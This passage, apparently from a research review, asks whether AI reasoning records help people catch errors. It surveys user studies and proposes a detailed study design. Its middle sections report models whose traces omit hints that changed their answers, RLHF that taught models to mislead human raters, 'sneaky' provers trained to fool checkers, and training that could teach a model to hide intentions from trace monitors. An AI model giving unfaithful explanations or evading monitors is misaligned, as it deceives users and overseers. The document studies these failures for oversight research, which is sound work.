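The disclaimer's higher d′ does not have this problem, but judging by the group sizes, chance could explain the difference (p ≈ 0.1). There were also only two logic questions, and the disclaimer did not improve appropriate reliance on the jar estimates. None of the three changes significantly improved the accuracy of people's final answers on either task.

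Participants got 36% of the logic questions right alone and 46% with the AI's advice. They would have got 62% right if they had chosen the correct answer whenever either their own first answer or the AI's was right.

### Evidence without a verdict

If an AI's verdict misleads people, a display could omit the verdict and show only the evidence. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested this on a realistic task, asking people to judge whether single sentences written by Gemini were factually accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. Separate groups, averaging 72 people each, saw different parts of this output.

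The main analysis covers 280 difficult sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence and was right about 60% of the time. On the sentences it got right, people who saw its search results and selected quotations, but not its reasoning or verdict, judged 79.3% correctly, compared with 71.3% for people without help. On the sentences it got wrong, the figures were 64.0% and 61.5%. Only the first difference was statistically significant.

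Adding the reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the fact-checker was right, but made people significantly less accurate than the unassisted group when it was wrong. The two effects roughly cancelled out. Both displays included the quotations, so this is strong evidence that a fuller record is not always better.

The case for showing evidence alone is weaker. The group shown only evidence had an overall accuracy of 73.3%, significantly above the unassisted group (p = 0.023), but the researchers tested nine forms of assistance, and this result would not be significant after a standard correction for nine comparisons. The figures for the unassisted group are also inconsistent. Jain and colleagues report its overall accuracy as 69.3%, but its scores of 71.3% and 61.5% should average to about 67%.

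In a later, larger round of experiments, with about 470 people in each group, evidence alone made no significant difference (p = 0.647). The display with the reasoning, verdict and confidence score now made people less accurate overall. Jain and colleagues attribute this to practice, because unassisted raters from the same pool had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set of sentences. Better raters may well need someone else's search results less. But we would also expect the later result if the original benefit had been partly luck.

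### Critiques and debates

A critique gives the reader something to look for. In 2024, OpenAI introduced CriticGPT, a model that wrote critiques of code produced by ChatGPT. According to Jain and colleagues, CriticGPT did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. Critiques that covered more problems also tended to invent more. An invented bug wastes a programmer's time, and a programmer who believes it may change correct code.

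Researchers have since tested setups in which models argue for opposing answers. Jain and colleagues describe the results as mixed, with debate helping only when the debaters know something the judge doesn't. Their own experiment included a simple debate, which showed people one full set of evidence and reasoning for "accurate" and another for "inaccurate". Seeing both sides avoided the harm of seeing one side with its verdict, but also removed the benefit. People did about as well as without help, and significantly worse than with the evidence alone.

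Showing people arguments for and against an answer looked more promising in Palod and colleagues' study, but the study was small and its participants mostly couldn't solve the problems themselves. Jain's participants could search the web, so they had another way to check. Neither study varied how specific the objections were, although an objection that names the exact error should take far less effort to check than a vague one.

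### Experts

Expertise could make a record more or less useful. A pharmacist doesn't need the six steps to check the syrup dose, but can test a claim in the record about how two drugs interact, which a parent would have to take on trust. On the cost-benefit account, a record should help most when an expert can easily judge each step but would take a long time to produce the whole answer.

Professionals also have different incentives from those of paid volunteers. A missed diagnosis can harm a patient and end a doctor's career, which should encourage checking, but a full waiting room leaves less time for it. Vasconcelos and colleagues warn that practitioners in medicine or law may weigh these pressures differently from the participants in their study.

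Two studies in clinical settings found no benefit from older kinds of explanation. Fok and Weld list a study of sepsis treatment in which scores for each factor's importance did not lead to better decisions than the person or the AI could make alone. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* describes another in which people accepted recommendations about equally often with such scores as with examples of similar cases. Neither study used step-by-step reasoning in prose, which a physician could at least compare with the patient's notes, so they are poor evidence about how experts would use a language model's record.

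The practised raters in the DeepMind study are a closer comparison, although they were online workers who had got better at one task, not professionals. Their results suggest that help designed for beginners can hinder people as they improve. In Palod and colleagues' study, the few people who said they already knew an answer did no better with a record than without one.

### The price of more checking

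Checking takes time. In the jar task, some people saw the model's estimate and others had to work it out themselves. Relative to the time they took on their first attempt, those who had to work it out spent nearly twice as long on the advice. Some of them apparently decided it wasn't worth the effort. When moving towards the advice would have helped, they moved at all in 67% of cases, compared with 91% for people who saw the estimate. Highlighting also took significantly longer, while the disclaimer added little time.

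Designs meant to make people check more also get worse ratings from users. Each of the three changes in Bo's study made participants find the advice less helpful, and highlighting also lowered their ratings of its accuracy. In *To Trust or to Think*, people rated the delayed designs as more complex than the immediate ones (2.95 against 2.64 out of 5). The more people trusted the AI or liked using it, the worse they did when it was wrong.

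Whether the delayed designs are worth using depends on how often the AI is wrong. They raised people's accuracy by 19 percentage points on questions the AI got wrong and lowered it by roughly five on those it got right. If people behaved the same way at other error rates, the gain would outweigh the loss only when the AI was wrong more than about one time in five. Below that rate, the delay would lower overall accuracy and take longer. The threshold would be much lower for drug doses.

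It can be reasonable not to check. Fok and Weld give the example of a person who is right 60% of the time working with an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. Following the AI when unsure is the right policy for that person, even on the rare occasion when the AI is wrong. They compare this to a photographer who leaves the camera on automatic but takes over in snow, where automatic exposure often fails.

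The DeepMind study likewise sent people only the sentences on which the fact-checker's confidence was lowest, about 15% of the total. The fact-checker alone was right on 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences. Overall accuracy rose to 89.3% when groups of unassisted people decided the doubtful sentences by majority vote, and to 91.3% when the groups were given the evidence. Practice may explain some of the difference, because the people with evidence took part later, and unassisted people in the final round raised overall accuracy to 90.3%.

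This approach saves a lot of checking, but it needs a confidence score that predicts errors. The fact-checker's score came from running the model 50 times on each sentence and counting how often it reached the same verdict. Asking a model how sure it is may not work as well. In Cohen and colleagues' logic experiment, anyone who had used ChatGPT-5's own confidence ratings to decide what to check would have left many of its mistakes unchecked.

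## What if the record is not a true account of how the answer was produced?

Suppose a bank uses a language model to advise on loans. One applicant earns £30,000 a year, owes £12,000, has held the same job for six years and missed a payment last spring. The model recommends refusal. The reason given in its record is that debts equal to 40% of a year's income and a recent missed payment outweigh the steady job. An auditor checks each line and finds nothing wrong, then changes only the applicant's postcode and runs the application again. This time the model recommends approval, and the recorded reason is that six years in one job outweigh a moderate debt and a single missed payment. Every fact in both records is true, but neither includes the postcode, which decided the outcome.

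The syrup calculation leaves much less room for this. If the parent had added "I make it 60 ml" and the model had been swayed towards that figure, its record would have had to contain a false step, because correct steps lead to 50 ml. The parent could find that error without learning why the model made it, whereas the auditor has no error to find.

### How often do traces leave out what changed the answer?

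Researchers look for hidden influences much as the auditor did, by changing the input and seeing whether the answer changes. Miles Turpin and colleagues gave the first well-known demonstration in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Turpin's team added biasing features to prompts, such as a pattern in the position of the right answers or an answer credited to an authority. These features changed the models' answers, but the step-by-step explanations never mentioned them.

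In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues extended the test to reasoning models, which are trained to write a long trace before answering. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, they inserted six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions and examined the cases where a hint influenced the answer. By Young's account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. Traces that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it, so a long trace is not evidence of full disclosure.

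Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong option. The five hints written as text changed the answer to that option in 10,276 runs, about a third of the total. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the trace openly relied on the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained very little of the variation.

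| Hint | Answers changed | Acknowledged, by the judge | Acknowledged, by keywords and a panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You chose this option in an earlier conversation" | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| "A Stanford professor believes it is this option" | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data tags that contain an answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| "The automated grader expects this option" | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
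| An answer key from unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The last column counts any trace with a telltale phrase, such as a mention of what the professor believes, and a panel of three other models judges the rest. The two methods differ most on traces involving the professor's opinion. Nearly every trace seems to have mentioned that opinion, but in almost half the judge didn't find that the answer depended on it. A trace can mention the opinion and then present the professor's option as the result of a physics calculation, though a reader who notices the mention at least has a warning.

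These rates are uncertain. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this study and 39% in the one by Chen and colleagues. Young attributes the higher rate to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement.

The hint may also have had no influence in some of the silent cases. Young ran each question only once without a hint, so a model that would have changed its answer anyway counts as influenced if it switches to the hinted option. Reordering the options alone produced 186 such changes in 5,976 runs. If chance produced as many with the "earlier conversation" hint, it would account for more than a quarter of that hint's 650 cases, and the acknowledgement rate among the rest would be about 50%, not 35.5%.

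Most users of commercial chatbots never see a raw trace, and those who read only the explanation in the final answer will miss most mentions of the hint. In another of Young's counts, keywords that refer to the hint appeared in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young suggests that models "systematically suppress" the acknowledgement, but a keyword count can't establish this, because a model that has to pick one option may write very little in its final answer.

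### What developers report about their own models

A hint test detects only one way for a trace to be unfaithful. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three, each with its own test:

- The model settles on an answer and then produces reasons for it. Hints can expose this, as above.
- The model needs the extra computation that comes with writing a trace, but the words don't reflect that computation. Researchers delete or corrupt steps and see whether the answer suffers as expected.
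- The exact wording carries information that an ordinary reader can't see. Researchers paraphrase the trace and see whether the model does worse.

Davies and Bearman found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish something relevant, but none reports a full set of these tests. In Anthropic's scores, "unfaithful thinking" persists, though less so in more powerful models. Google DeepMind rates how legible its traces are but doesn't regularly report on faithfulness.

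In the most detailed account, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a second model read Astra's traces and answered questions about what Astra had done. It did worse than with traces from the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because Astra's are shorter and sometimes empty. On one set of health questions, the gap remained even when the traces were equally long. OpenAI changed the input in a controlled way that shifted Astra's answers, but the trace gave "an independent-looking rationale". Astra's final answers to the same questions mentioned the change more often than Sol's did, so the trace doesn't always reveal more than the final answer about what influenced the model.

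OpenAI also reports a case in which the trace was unrelated to the answer. The prompt asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and instructed the model to think about anything else. Astra's trace describes sunlight on a desk and a mug by a window, but its answer was correct. Astra was following an instruction, and the question needed little more than recall. But Astra can also do much mathematics without a trace. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that it solves half of competition problems at a difficulty of 30.9 minutes without writing any reasoning, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute warns that the estimate may be too high if some of the problems were in Astra's training data. Even so, a model of this kind probably doesn't need six written lines to find a syrup dose, and could have reached the answer before writing the first one.

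There is more direct evidence that a record can misrepresent how the answer was produced. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to predict whether the model would use a hint. The probes predicted this before the model had written a word, and did so as well as a language model that read the entire trace.

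Some of the evidence on explanations is positive. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations help other models predict its behaviour on average, though not for some models and topics. About 7% of explanations from frontier models were so misleading that every predictor got the behaviour wrong, compared with about 15% for two small models. A bank's model could give explanations that make most of its decisions predictable and still leave out the postcode in the few decisions that depended on it.

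### What can a reader notice?

The tests so far used models as judges, monitors and predictors, except for two experiments with people. Neither experiment provides much evidence that readers notice an unfaithful record.

In *Why Would You Suggest That?* (Sharma, Siu and colleagues, 2024), 99 people imagined that they were reporters choosing a headline with an AI's help. They saw 11 styles of response. Some gave the model's explanation for its suggestion, and others gave an explanation the researchers had told the model to make false. When people rated the responses one at a time, their agreement with "I trust this assistant" averaged close to 4 out of 5 and didn't differ significantly between styles (p = 0.60). But they ranked the false explanations lower when they compared responses side by side.

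The single ratings don't prove that people trusted the two kinds of explanation equally, because the study wasn't set up to rule out a small difference. The "genuine" explanations may also not have been accurate. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed so, and nobody compared these explanations with the model's actual process. In the rankings, participants may have noticed only that the false explanations were less relevant to the headline, not that they misdescribed how the model chose it. The loan record is entirely relevant, so it might have ranked well. People at home also rarely have a second explanation to compare.

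Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, measured part of the process. They took traces by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 for 15 school arithmetic problems, deleted one earlier sentence at a time and had the model regenerate a later sentence. If the later sentence's meaning changed, the deleted sentence had influenced it. Then 80 people with university degrees answered 50 questions about which of four sentences would change a later one if removed. They could even see how the changed sentence would begin.

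Participants chose correctly 29.0% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The best participant scored 48%. Taking longer, having a scientific background and using AI frequently made no significant difference. On 25 questions, half of the total, at least 50% of participants chose the same answer, but that answer was right on only 10 of them (40%, though the paper's abstract gives 42%). Guessing would get 10 or more of 25 questions right about 7% of the time.

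People scored 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's traces and 20.9% on Qwen-3's. The Qwen-3 score is below the rate for guessing, so on those questions people seem to have followed a consistent but wrong idea of how the parts of the text were connected.

In one question, for example, a man runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model later writes in its reasoning, "Each sprint is 60 meters." The earlier sentence that influenced this one was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without it, the model started writing a question about what to find first. A reader would naturally trace the 60 metres to the earlier sentence that restates the problem, but the model could do without that sentence because the figure is also in the question.

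The test therefore measures what influenced each successive sentence of the text, not what determined the answer, and the models solved all 15 problems. It is good evidence against reading a trace as an account of how the model reached its conclusion, at least for these two models and easy arithmetic, but it is not evidence that people would miss a wrong multiplication.

Neither experiment included a hidden cue that had changed an answer. A reader with only one of the two loan records couldn't detect the postcode's influence, because nothing in the text shows it. The only way left to detect such an influence is to compare answers given with and without the cue. For example, a parent who has mentioned a guess of 60 ml can ask again in a new conversation without the guess and see whether the answer changes.

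### When training rewards what convinces

Developers commonly train models on human approval, which rewards errors that raters miss. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 40 of them wrong, and raters catch 24 of the errors and miss 16. Training on their ratings discourages the 24 and rewards the 16 as if they were right. The model might then learn to answer those 24 correctly. Or it might still get 40 wrong but make 12 of the 24 errors harder to spot, so that people accept 28 wrong answers instead of 16. Approval rises in both cases, and the ratings alone don't show which has happened.

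*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2024), reported a harmful effect of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People had a few minutes to judge each output, which was either an answer to a question about a long text or a computer program. Although nobody had instructed the models to mislead, the share of their wrong outputs that people accepted rose after RLHF by about 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs, while the models got no better at the tasks.

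In the same year, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried to train models to write solutions that are easier to check, in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. A small model learned to tell right solutions to school mathematics problems from wrong ones. A larger model earned rewards in a "helpful" role for correct solutions that the small model accepted, and in a "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that fooled it. As training went on, people working under time pressure judged the helpful solutions more accurately, so training against a weak automatic checker can make correct work easier for people to check. But the same training also made the sneaky solutions harder for them to catch.

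Models have changed a great deal since 2024, and most of the later evidence is about the models, not their readers. According to Young, Chen and colleagues found that when a model learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward, this appeared in its traces less than 2% of the time. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) cites a study in which two common kinds of further training could weaken faithfulness. One of these, direct preference optimisation, trains a model on people's choices between pairs of responses. Davies and Bearman warn that penalising particular content in a trace can teach a model to leave out a bad intention while still acting on it.

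Reasoning records have not clearly become easier to check either. The AI Security Institute found that Astra writes its raw reasoning in a more compressed style than earlier OpenAI models, with more unclear phrases. Davies and Bearman propose that developers rate legibility from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow), and Google DeepMind already reports something similar. Such a rating measures readability, not whether the steps are right. None of this later work repeats Wen's comparison of readers before and after a model's training, so the 24- and 18-point figures are a poor guide to how much current models mislead their users.

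### Is a trace an explanation?

Some researchers conclude that nobody should present traces as explanations. Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues titled a 2025 paper *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, and Fazl Barez and colleagues titled one from the same year *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. Palod and colleagues, who include Kambhampati, cite experiments in which traces led to correct answers without having to mean anything to a reader. If a trace can help a model without making sense, then a trace that does make sense is weak evidence that the model used it as a person would. Fernandes and colleagues call traces "user-facing interface artifacts" and study only how people respond to them.

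Readers may wrongly think they know why a decision came out as it did. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) warns that plausible but unfaithful explanations can make people overconfident in a model's decisions. It proposes comparing the concepts that most affect a model's answers with the concepts its explanations mention. In the loan example, the postcode would be among the concepts that most affect the answers, but the explanations would not mention it.

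Lim and colleagues took the opposing view in their study of formats, arguing that a record can be used to check an answer however the record was produced, as a proof can. Young attributes a related argument to Baker and colleagues, that a trace can help someone monitor a model even if it doesn't mirror the computation, as long as its content tends to correlate with the behaviour of interest.

These views conflict less than they seem to, because they suit different tasks. For a drug dose, a proof or a claim about what a document contains, correct steps establish the answer even if the model didn't use them to produce it. For a loan, a job application or the grade of an essay, true statements can support either outcome, so the reader needs to know which considerations affected the decision. An unfaithful record is useless for that, and harmful if the auditor stops looking because of it. Many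 tasks raise both kinds of question. In legal advice, a client can look up the clause the model quotes, but can't verify from the record why the model treated one precedent as more important than another.

The comparison with proofs also assumes that the record is complete and that the reader checks all of it. A parent who checks only four of the six lines is trusting the process that produced the other two. If training has favoured errors that people overlook, an error is most likely to be in the lines the parent didn't check.

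### What a planted error can test

Zhou, Lim, Sun and Park and their colleagues planted errors in a record's reasoning that a reader could find in the text or by comparing it with the question. Their experiments measure how well people check the content of a record, faithful or not, but provide no information about hidden influences. Readers could catch every planted error using a display that still gave the bank's auditor no sign of the postcode.

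The same limit applies to experiments that use a model's own mistakes, such as those by Palod and by Fernandes and their colleagues. They score people on whether the answer is right, and a model can reach a right answer for a reason that its record omits. To study hidden influences, an experimenter would first have to run the model with and without a cue to establish which answers the cue changed. Readers would then judge from the record whether the cue had mattered. Some cases would have to include a cue that made no difference, because otherwise a reader who said that every cue mattered would get a perfect score.

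## What would a study have to show?

The claim that reasoning records help people check answers is too vague to test. A testable version would be:

*For these readers, tasks and errors, the record raises sensitivity (d′) above what the same readers achieve by the best use of the same time without it, and it raises trust no further than the model's accuracy warrants.*

The first phrase ties the result to a setting because explanations helped students in one of the experiments by Cohen and colleagues but had no measurable effect in another. The part about time sets a demanding comparison because the record has to do better than redoing the calculation from the label.

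To show that records help people trust outputs, a study has to measure trust in a way that researchers can compare with accuracy, for example by asking readers to estimate the chance that each answer is right. If a model is right 95% of the time and readers estimate 85%, a record that raises their estimate to 93% has corrected most of an underestimate. The record shouldn't raise their estimate above 95%, or make them more confident in wrong answers.

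This version covers only checking answers. Testing the claim that records reveal hidden influences, such as the applicant's postcode in a loan decision, requires the other kind of experiment described earlier.

### Which results would count for or against it

| Result | What it means for the claim |
|---|---|
| d′ is higher with the record than with equal time or a placebo record, and trust stays within bounds | Supported for that setting |
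| d′ rises as much with a placebo record | Refuted: the content of the record added nothing |
| d′ is higher than with the answer only, but no higher than with equal time | Refuted: other ways of checking work as well |
| Readers accept more of everything, or less of everything, and d′ stays the same | Refuted: the record changed how willing they are to accept answers |
| d′ rises, but so does confidence in the wrong answers | Half supported: readers catch more errors but are surer of those they miss |
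| The estimate is compatible with both no gain and a useful one | Open |

A result counts as a refutation only if it is precise enough to rule out a worthwhile gain. A finding of "no significant difference" between two groups of 25 is not that precise, so it belongs in the last row.

A study would still be useful if it found that a placebo record helped people as much as a real one. That result might mean that any text beside the answer makes people slow down, in which case a company could get the same benefit from a short delay, without implying that it was showing the model's reasoning.

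Some results fall outside the table. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three studies of people checking the work of an AI agent that operates a computer. A new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster, which is a real benefit. They were also more confident, but this was unjustified because their accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

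### From the laboratory to a thousand answers

Suppose a children's health line uses a model to draft answers about medicine doses. Nurses read each draft and flag any that look wrong, and a pharmacist spends five minutes checking each flagged draft. Out of 1,000 drafts, 50 are wrong.

| | Without the record | With the record |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught, out of 50 | 20 | 30 |
| Correct drafts flagged, out of 950 | 95 | 190 |
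| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.03 | 1.09 |
| Response bias, c | 0.77 | 0.29 |

With the record, the nurses catch ten more errors and send the pharmacist 95 more correct drafts. The record therefore pays only if a missed error costs more than 9.5 needless checks, or about 48 minutes of the pharmacist's time. In general, the break-even point is

(rise in false-alarm rate × share of outputs that are correct) ÷ (rise in detection rate × share that are wrong)

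which here is (0.10 × 0.95) ÷ (0.20 × 0.05) = 9.5. In a laboratory where half the drafts were wrong, the same nurses with the same rates would catch 100 more errors for 50 more needless checks, and the break-even point would be half a check. For a model that is wrong once in a hundred drafts, it would be 49.5.

Reading the record also takes time. If it adds 30 seconds to each draft, the nurses spend over eight more hours on 1,000 drafts, as long as the pharmacist takes for 100 checks. If an hour of a nurse's time costs the same as an hour of the pharmacist's, the break-even point rises from 9.5 checks to 19.5.

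Catching a wrong dose for a child could easily be worth that much. But even then the health line might not need the record, because d′ has hardly changed and the nurses have mainly become more suspicious. If their manager told them to flag more drafts until they flagged 190 correct ones, they would catch about 29 errors without any record. Weighing caught errors against false alarms can therefore favour a display that fails the sensitivity test, so a study should report both results.

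### Why people miss rare errors

The calculation also assumes that nurses catch the same share of errors whether half the drafts are wrong or one in twenty. Research on visual search suggests that they would catch a smaller share when errors are rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people look for a target among other objects. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that trained radiologists and airport screeners show it too.

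According to one leading account, people who rarely find a target start to demand more evidence before they report one, and they also stop searching sooner. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's response bias shifted towards reporting no target by 1.8 standard deviations on average, while their sensitivity did not change reliably. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies tended to report larger shifts.

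A similar shift could easily cancel the apparent benefit of a record. Suppose nurses with the record catch 60% of errors and flag 20% of correct drafts when half the drafts are wrong. If errors then become rare and c rises by 0.5 as a result, the nurses catch 40% of errors and flag 9% of correct drafts, although their d′ has not changed.

Mind wandering is another possible cause. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, 2026) compared searches in which 10% or 50% of displays contained a target, and attributed most of the misses to lapses of attention. The cause matters when choosing a remedy, because lowering the threshold for flagging won't help a nurse who isn't paying attention.

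It is uncertain how much of this applies to reasoning records. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every trial whether they were right, and nurses on a health line would seldom get that feedback. In some classification tasks without it, people do the opposite and widen a rare category to include borderline cases. For example, a nurse who hasn't seen a real error all morning might start flagging drafts for clumsy wording.

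*Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024) is the closest test with AI outputs. People decided whether a picture contained a T among similar shapes, while a simulated AI drew a box around any shape it identified as a T. In one experiment, 208 people worked with an AI that was right between 50% and 95% of the time. When the AI boxed the wrong shape in a picture with no T, people could see the mistake just by looking inside the box. They overlooked significantly more of these mistakes when the AI was right 95% of the time than when it was right 50% of the time.

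This evidence is limited. At 95% accuracy each person saw only two such mistakes, and a larger experiment, with an AI that was right 70% to 90% of the time, found a nonsignificant trend in the same direction. A box on a picture is also much quicker to check than a page of reasoning. No experiment on reasoning records seems to have varied only how often the model is wrong.

Matzen and colleagues also found a link between trust and missed errors. Among people whose AI was right half the time, those who overestimated its accuracy answered 67% of trials correctly when the AI was wrong, compared with 85% for those who estimated it accurately. The two groups did equally well when the AI was right. The comparison was exploratory, and missing errors could have caused the overestimates, since people who miss an AI's mistakes will think it makes few.

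The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's team tried seven remedies and only one raised detection. That remedy, which mixed in short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, also raised false alarms. A health line could similarly slip known errors into the nurses' queue. This might mostly make the nurses more suspicious, but it would at least show the manager how many errors they catch.

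### Would the result hold in use?

A study should test people on errors that the current model makes, because planted errors may be easier to see. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts detected 55% of the four-point errors but only 29% of the two-point errors. Planting only large errors would have overstated how well they catch smaller ones. The experts also revised their own ratings about as often after a wrong AI rating (21%) as after a right one (17%), so a study should record people's final decisions as well as which errors they notice.

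The study should use records as long as the ones people will read in practice. Lim and colleagues used solutions that averaged fewer than four steps, but people checking the computer agent's much longer record missed small errors with large consequences.

Results for beginners may not hold for professionals, or the reverse. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Accuracy fell sharply in both groups, but a trial of only one would have given a badly wrong estimate of the risk for the other.

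The first ten suggestions in that experiment were always right, to establish the system's credibility. Real users may see weeks of correct answers before they meet an error, but nearly all the experiments on reasoning records last a single session. A study would need repeated sessions to show whether readers learn over time which steps tend to go wrong, or stop reading the record at all.

Each new model needs a new study, even if the display stays the same. Stronger models make fewer errors, and the remaining ones are probably subtler. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that the cost of checking can therefore rise as accuracy improves, and cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon that found supervisors need more pay to stay vigilant over a more accurate AI. Growing volume can also outweigh a gain in accuracy. In the paper's example, AI-assisted development triples the number of applications sent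 to a review agency and better screening halves the agency's error rate, so harmful approvals rise by half.

### One study in full

The health line could test its display with nurses who do this work. Each nurse judges 200 drafts in four weekly sessions of 50, approves or flags each draft, and estimates the chance that it is right. Ten of the 200 are wrong. The drafts are full-length outputs from the model the health line plans to use, and the mistakes in them are the model's own. The nurses get no feedback until the end of the study.

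The nurses work in three groups:

- The record group sees the parent's question, the medicine label, the draft and the record.
- The placebo group sees the same, with a placebo record in place of the real one.
- The equal-time group sees no record.

Each nurse has a calculator and a 50-minute session to divide among the drafts as they like. The equal-time group can therefore work out doses during the time the record group spends reading the records. Fixing the session length is simpler than matching each nurse's time on each draft to another nurse's.

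Payment should reflect how serious each kind of mistake is. If the health line considers a missed error as bad as ten needless checks, each nurse could start with a £10 bonus and lose 50p for every error missed and 5p for every correct draft flagged. A nurse who approved every draft would keep £5, and one who flagged every draft would keep 50p.

The primary outcome is the difference in d′ between the record group and each of the other two. The smallest worthwhile gain is 0.25. For nurses who catch 40% of errors and flag 10% of correct drafts, that means catching 50% of errors with no more false alarms, or five more errors caught per 1,000 drafts. At ten checks per error, catching those five is worth about four hours of the pharmacist's time.

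The health line should fix its decision rule in advance. It displays the record if all of these hold:

1. The 95% interval for the gain in d′ over the equal-time group is entirely above zero.
2. So is the interval for the gain over the placebo group.
3. Compared with the equal-time group, the record group's average estimate for wrong drafts has not risen by more than five percentage points, even at the upper end of the interval, and its average estimate for all drafts is no higher than 95%.

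If either interval for d′ lies entirely below 0.25, the record has failed, and the health line should leave it out. Any other result is inconclusive. This rule could let through a record whose true benefit is slightly below 0.25. Requiring the whole interval to be above 0.25 would prevent that, but would take many more nurses.

If 160 nurses finish in each group and the record truly beats both alternatives by 0.25, the study has about an 80% chance of meeting the first two conditions. This assumes that the study uses 60 different errors, that d′ varies between nurses with a standard deviation of 0.5, and that the record's benefit varies between errors with a standard deviation of 0.25. A pilot study should check both standard deviations. Lim and colleagues lost 13 of the 64 people who began a single online session, so the health line should recruit at least 200 nurses per group.

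Each nurse who finishes spends three hours and 40 minutes on the study, including 20 minutes of training. For 480 nurses that is 1,760 hours, and those who drop out might add another 220. The total of roughly 2,000 hours is about one person's full-time working year. If the model is wrong one time in twenty, finding 60 natural errors also means checking about 1,200 drafts. If two pharmacists each spend five minutes on every draft, that adds 200 hours.

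The study is expensive mostly because errors are kept rare. If half the drafts were wrong, each nurse would meet ten errors in 20 drafts instead of 200. The health line should therefore start with that cheaper version. Since rarity seems to change response bias much more than sensitivity (d′), a record that doesn't raise d′ when errors are common is unlikely to do so when they are rare. A record that does raise d′ still needs the longer study, because the shorter one can't show how many errors nurses will catch in practice or whether they will still be reading the record in the fourth week.

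### Who would use the result?

Developers could use such a study to decide what to put beside an answer. If the equal-time group did best, the health line's developer should drop the record and put the label and a calculator on the screen. If the placebo did as well as the record, writing better explanations would probably be wasted effort until someone found out what effect the extra text was having.

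Regulators need this kind of evidence where the law relies on people to catch an AI's mistakes. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems while they are in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to detect anomalies, interpret the output correctly, override it, and remain aware of "automation bias", a possible tendency to rely or over-rely on outputs automatically. The article mentions "interpretation tools" but does not require a reasoning record.

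Article 14 does not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 amending law, set new dates, which appear in the text on EUR-Lex. The article will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI covered by the product laws in Annex I. Most systems already on the market by then will fall under it only if their design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

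*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways of checking whether a company meets the requirement. An auditor could use a checklist, which might ask whether the company has warned the overseer about the tendency to trust AI outputs too much. Or researchers could run an experiment, watching overseers at work and counting how many wrong outputs they catch. Checklists are cheap, but a company can satisfy one without its staff catching any more errors. Experiments measure error-catching directly, but they are expensive, the results may not carry over to another setting, and it is unclear how often to repeat them as systems and staff change. Langer and colleagues suggest adding an experiment when the checklist doesn't give a clear result.

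There is a good case for requiring an experiment wherever a company relies on a reasoning record as its means of oversight. A record can satisfy a checklist item about interpreting outputs and still make overseers approve more wrong outputs. Telling overseers about automation bias may not prevent this, and *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law doesn't do enough to address design and context as causes of the bias.

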